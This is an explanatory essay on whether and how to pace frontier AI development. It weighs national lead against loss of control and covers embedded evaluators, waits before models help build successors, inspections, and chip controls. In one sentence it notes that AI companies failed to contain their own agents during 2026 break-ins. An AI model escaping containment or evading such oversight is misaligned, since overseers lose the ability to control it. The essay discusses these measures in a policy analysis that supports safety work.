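Some members of Congress want something similar. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on September 23, 2026, to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, and has urged Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. He and Representative Greg Casar also have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An American law could not stop a Chinese company, so someone who expects a less careful Chinese developer to take the lead should support such a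 bill only if an international agreement is likely to follow.

Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely.

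In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Dario Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The question is useful because it removes the worry about China. If Amodei would still refuse, his real disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about whether developers can make AI safe and what would be lost by waiting.

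The inequality leaves out the benefits that people would miss during a delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who shares this hope should add the missed benefits to the right side. They would probably be small for a slowdown of a few months, compared with even a one-percentage-point change in the risk of extinction, but they could be enormous for a ban lasting decades.

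### Would China slow down too?

Critics of an international slowdown say that nobody could verify it, so it would bind only the side that complied. If inspectors couldn't tell automated AI research from ordinary commercial work on the same chips, a country that kept the agreement would lose its lead to one that cheated.

Chinese critics also call the slowdown one-sided, but they think it favors the United States. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies," as Alberto reports. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but it has a point, because Amodei wants China to coordinate on safety while the United States denies it the best chips. A Chinese official could easily conclude that he was being asked to accept second place permanently.

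The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that coordination among democracies isn't enough for risks as large as the ones Amodei describes. It calls for experts to draw on arms control to design inspections that can work between rivals with little trust in each other, and for an international body with the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. The inspections seem worth developing whatever one thinks of pacing, because without them every proposal for a joint slowdown lacks a reliable way to check compliance. The international body is a much more distant prospect, since neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any willingness to let outsiders veto its companies' models.

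AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. An earlier plan from the same organization started with international coordination. Starting at home would let American regulators find out which inspections work before they ask China to accept them. It would also show Chinese officials that the United States was willing to restrain its own companies. But until China joined, the rules would slow American companies and not Chinese ones, reducing the US lead, so they would have to be mild or temporary.

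### Doubts about both dangers

Some people think it is too early to choose between these dangers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which changed the world over decades because people and organizations needed time to adapt. On this view, a few months' lead won't let one country dominate the others, and people will have time to correct mistakes as AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to accidents and misuse than take drastic measures to prevent a catastrophe they consider speculative.

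If both dangers are remote, both sides of the inequality are small, and neither an arms race nor a worldwide ban is justified. Ordinary regulation would be enough. The break-ins of 2026 did little lasting damage, which is consistent with this view. They are harder to reconcile with the expectation that organizations will keep people in charge as they adopt AI, because companies that specialize in AI failed to contain their own agents.

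### Does giving up regulation protect a lead?

Much of the case for putting the lead first assumes that regulation slows a country down. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety rules to win the race. One example is the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, which did not become law. Supporters said the United States would lose to China without it.

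Abiri accepts the goal of national security and argues that deregulation fails to achieve it, without asking whether cooperation would be better than competition. He says deregulation makes sense only if faster development produces a lasting lead, regulation seriously slows innovation, and the resulting speed makes the country safer overall, and he rejects all three assumptions.

He argues that a lead won't last, citing the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If an advantage disappears that quickly, a country that gives up safety rules to gain it will soon have lost both the rules and the advantage. However, the figures exaggerate how close the countries are, because two models can have similar scores even if one came out many months later. Supporters of chip controls would add that policy can make a lead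 last longer, but the controls work by slowing China down, so they don't justify removing safety rules at home.

Abiri's evidence that regulation can help innovation comes largely from other industries. He credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, and cites a review of research on environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Small effects show that companies can usually bear the cost of regulation, but not that regulation helps them innovate. The comparison also works better for some AI rules than for others. Reporting incidents or protecting model weights takes a developer some money and staff time, but a rule that makes it wait three months deliberately slows it down, and better engineering can't shorten the delay.

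He argues that deregulation leaves countries open to cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation in the near term. Later, AI could help small groups make biological weapons, and in the long term, competitors could rush to deploy AGI that nobody can control. Countries that remove their safeguards to stay ahead of one another therefore all become less safe, which explains his title.

This is a strong argument against abolishing safety rules. It is a weaker argument for slowing down, because a country could keep all its rules on testing and reporting and still develop AI as fast as those rules allow. It also doesn't address a government that most fears a rival's lead. That government might accept more misinformation and accidents in exchange for even a few months' advantage, if it thought those months would be decisive.

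### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures reduce the chance of losing control at little or no cost to the lead, so Alice and Ben could both support them.

| Measure | How it makes AI safer | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Keeps powerful models from people who would remove their safeguards | Protects it |
| Embedded evaluators | They can find problems during training, before a release | Small, if they keep commercial secrets |
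| Prompt reporting of incidents | Other companies can fix the same weakness | Small |
| Waiting before a new model helps build the next one | People have time to examine the model | Shortens it, unless rivals wait too |
| A limit on compute for research | Safety research has more time to catch up | Shortens it, unless rivals accept a limit |

Protecting weights has the broadest appeal, because stolen weights could wipe out both the lead and the time it was supposed to provide. But it can slow a company down. Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company that does this work properly may therefore fall a little behind one that doesn't, unless a rule requires both to do it.

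Embedded evaluators could also make other agreements easier to keep by checking that companies comply, since no company wants to slow down while its competitors cheat. But thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, in order to protect their trade secrets. Evaluators who see only what a company chooses to show them are much less useful for checking its promises.

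Companies could also keep building new models but delay their release. Elon Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delaying release would preserve most of the lead but do little about accidents inside the companies.

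### Limits on automated research

Limits on automated AI research force a choice between lead and safety. The economics writer Noah Smith, introducing the Institute for Progress' *Should We Pace AI Self-Improvement?*, calls these limits the biggest question in the debate about pacing. Automated research could let AI improve faster than people can check it, so a limit might prevent the most dangerous kind of progress. But a country would also be most afraid to give up that kind of progress if its rival kept going.

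Anthropic has adopted a small limit of this kind. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and Amodei says the wait could become longer. He has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every frontier company.

How much a wait slows progress depends on how long each generation of models takes to build. The table assumes that work on the next generation can't begin until the wait is over.

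| Time to build each generation | Progress lost with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 12% | 38% | 47% |
| 50 days | 22% | 55% | 64% |
| 20 days | 41% | 75% | 82% |

The actual losses would be smaller, because researchers could carry on with older models during the wait. But the table shows why Amodei calls the rule a speed limit. It has a modest effect while people do most of the research, and a much larger one if AI begins to produce new generations in weeks. That is also when a rival that didn't wait would gain the most.

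Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a company work out how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would make it fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor." The exception is sensible in principle, since being careful is no use if a reckless company takes over. But most companies believe they are more careful than their competitors. Evaluators embedded in American companies could provide evidence about which ones are, but there are no such evaluators in China, so an American company could invoke the exception whenever a Chinese model looked close.

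### What companies and governments had adopted by December 2026

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and Amodei's second essay is largely a proposal for laws it might pass. Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally. The law would keep the independent tests and the power to block unsafe models that he proposed earlier. It would also require embedded evaluators, a wait before new models could help build their successors, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the law. To protect the lead, he supports three chip bills: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts.

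thezvi agrees with much of this but doubts that risk assessments would constrain a company that wanted to evade them, because it could follow the rules on paper and ignore their purpose. Casar replied to Amodei's essay that laws are better than blog posts.

Most of the measures in force are voluntary. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Altman has promised that OpenAI will admit them too. The two governments have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, and the White House accord calls for outside auditors. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, the United States also has a national policy on screening orders for synthetic genetic material. This policy serves both safety and the lead, since it makes it harder to build a biological weapon with AI's help and doesn't slow AI research.

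OpenAI has proposed a way to measure pacing. It published figures on how the *perplexity* of its models has improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The figures would let outsiders compare how quickly companies improve their pretraining, but would miss much of the progress that comes from reinforcement learning.

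AI companies do not appear to have slowed much so far. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on November 5 that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. Even if the 14-day wait reduced that pace by 12 percent, Anthropic would still be developing AI about 75 percent faster than a year earlier. The company has put off pretraining its next model until January, but it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. OpenAI also released new models that month. Both companies say they always meant to moderate their pace and never promised to stop.
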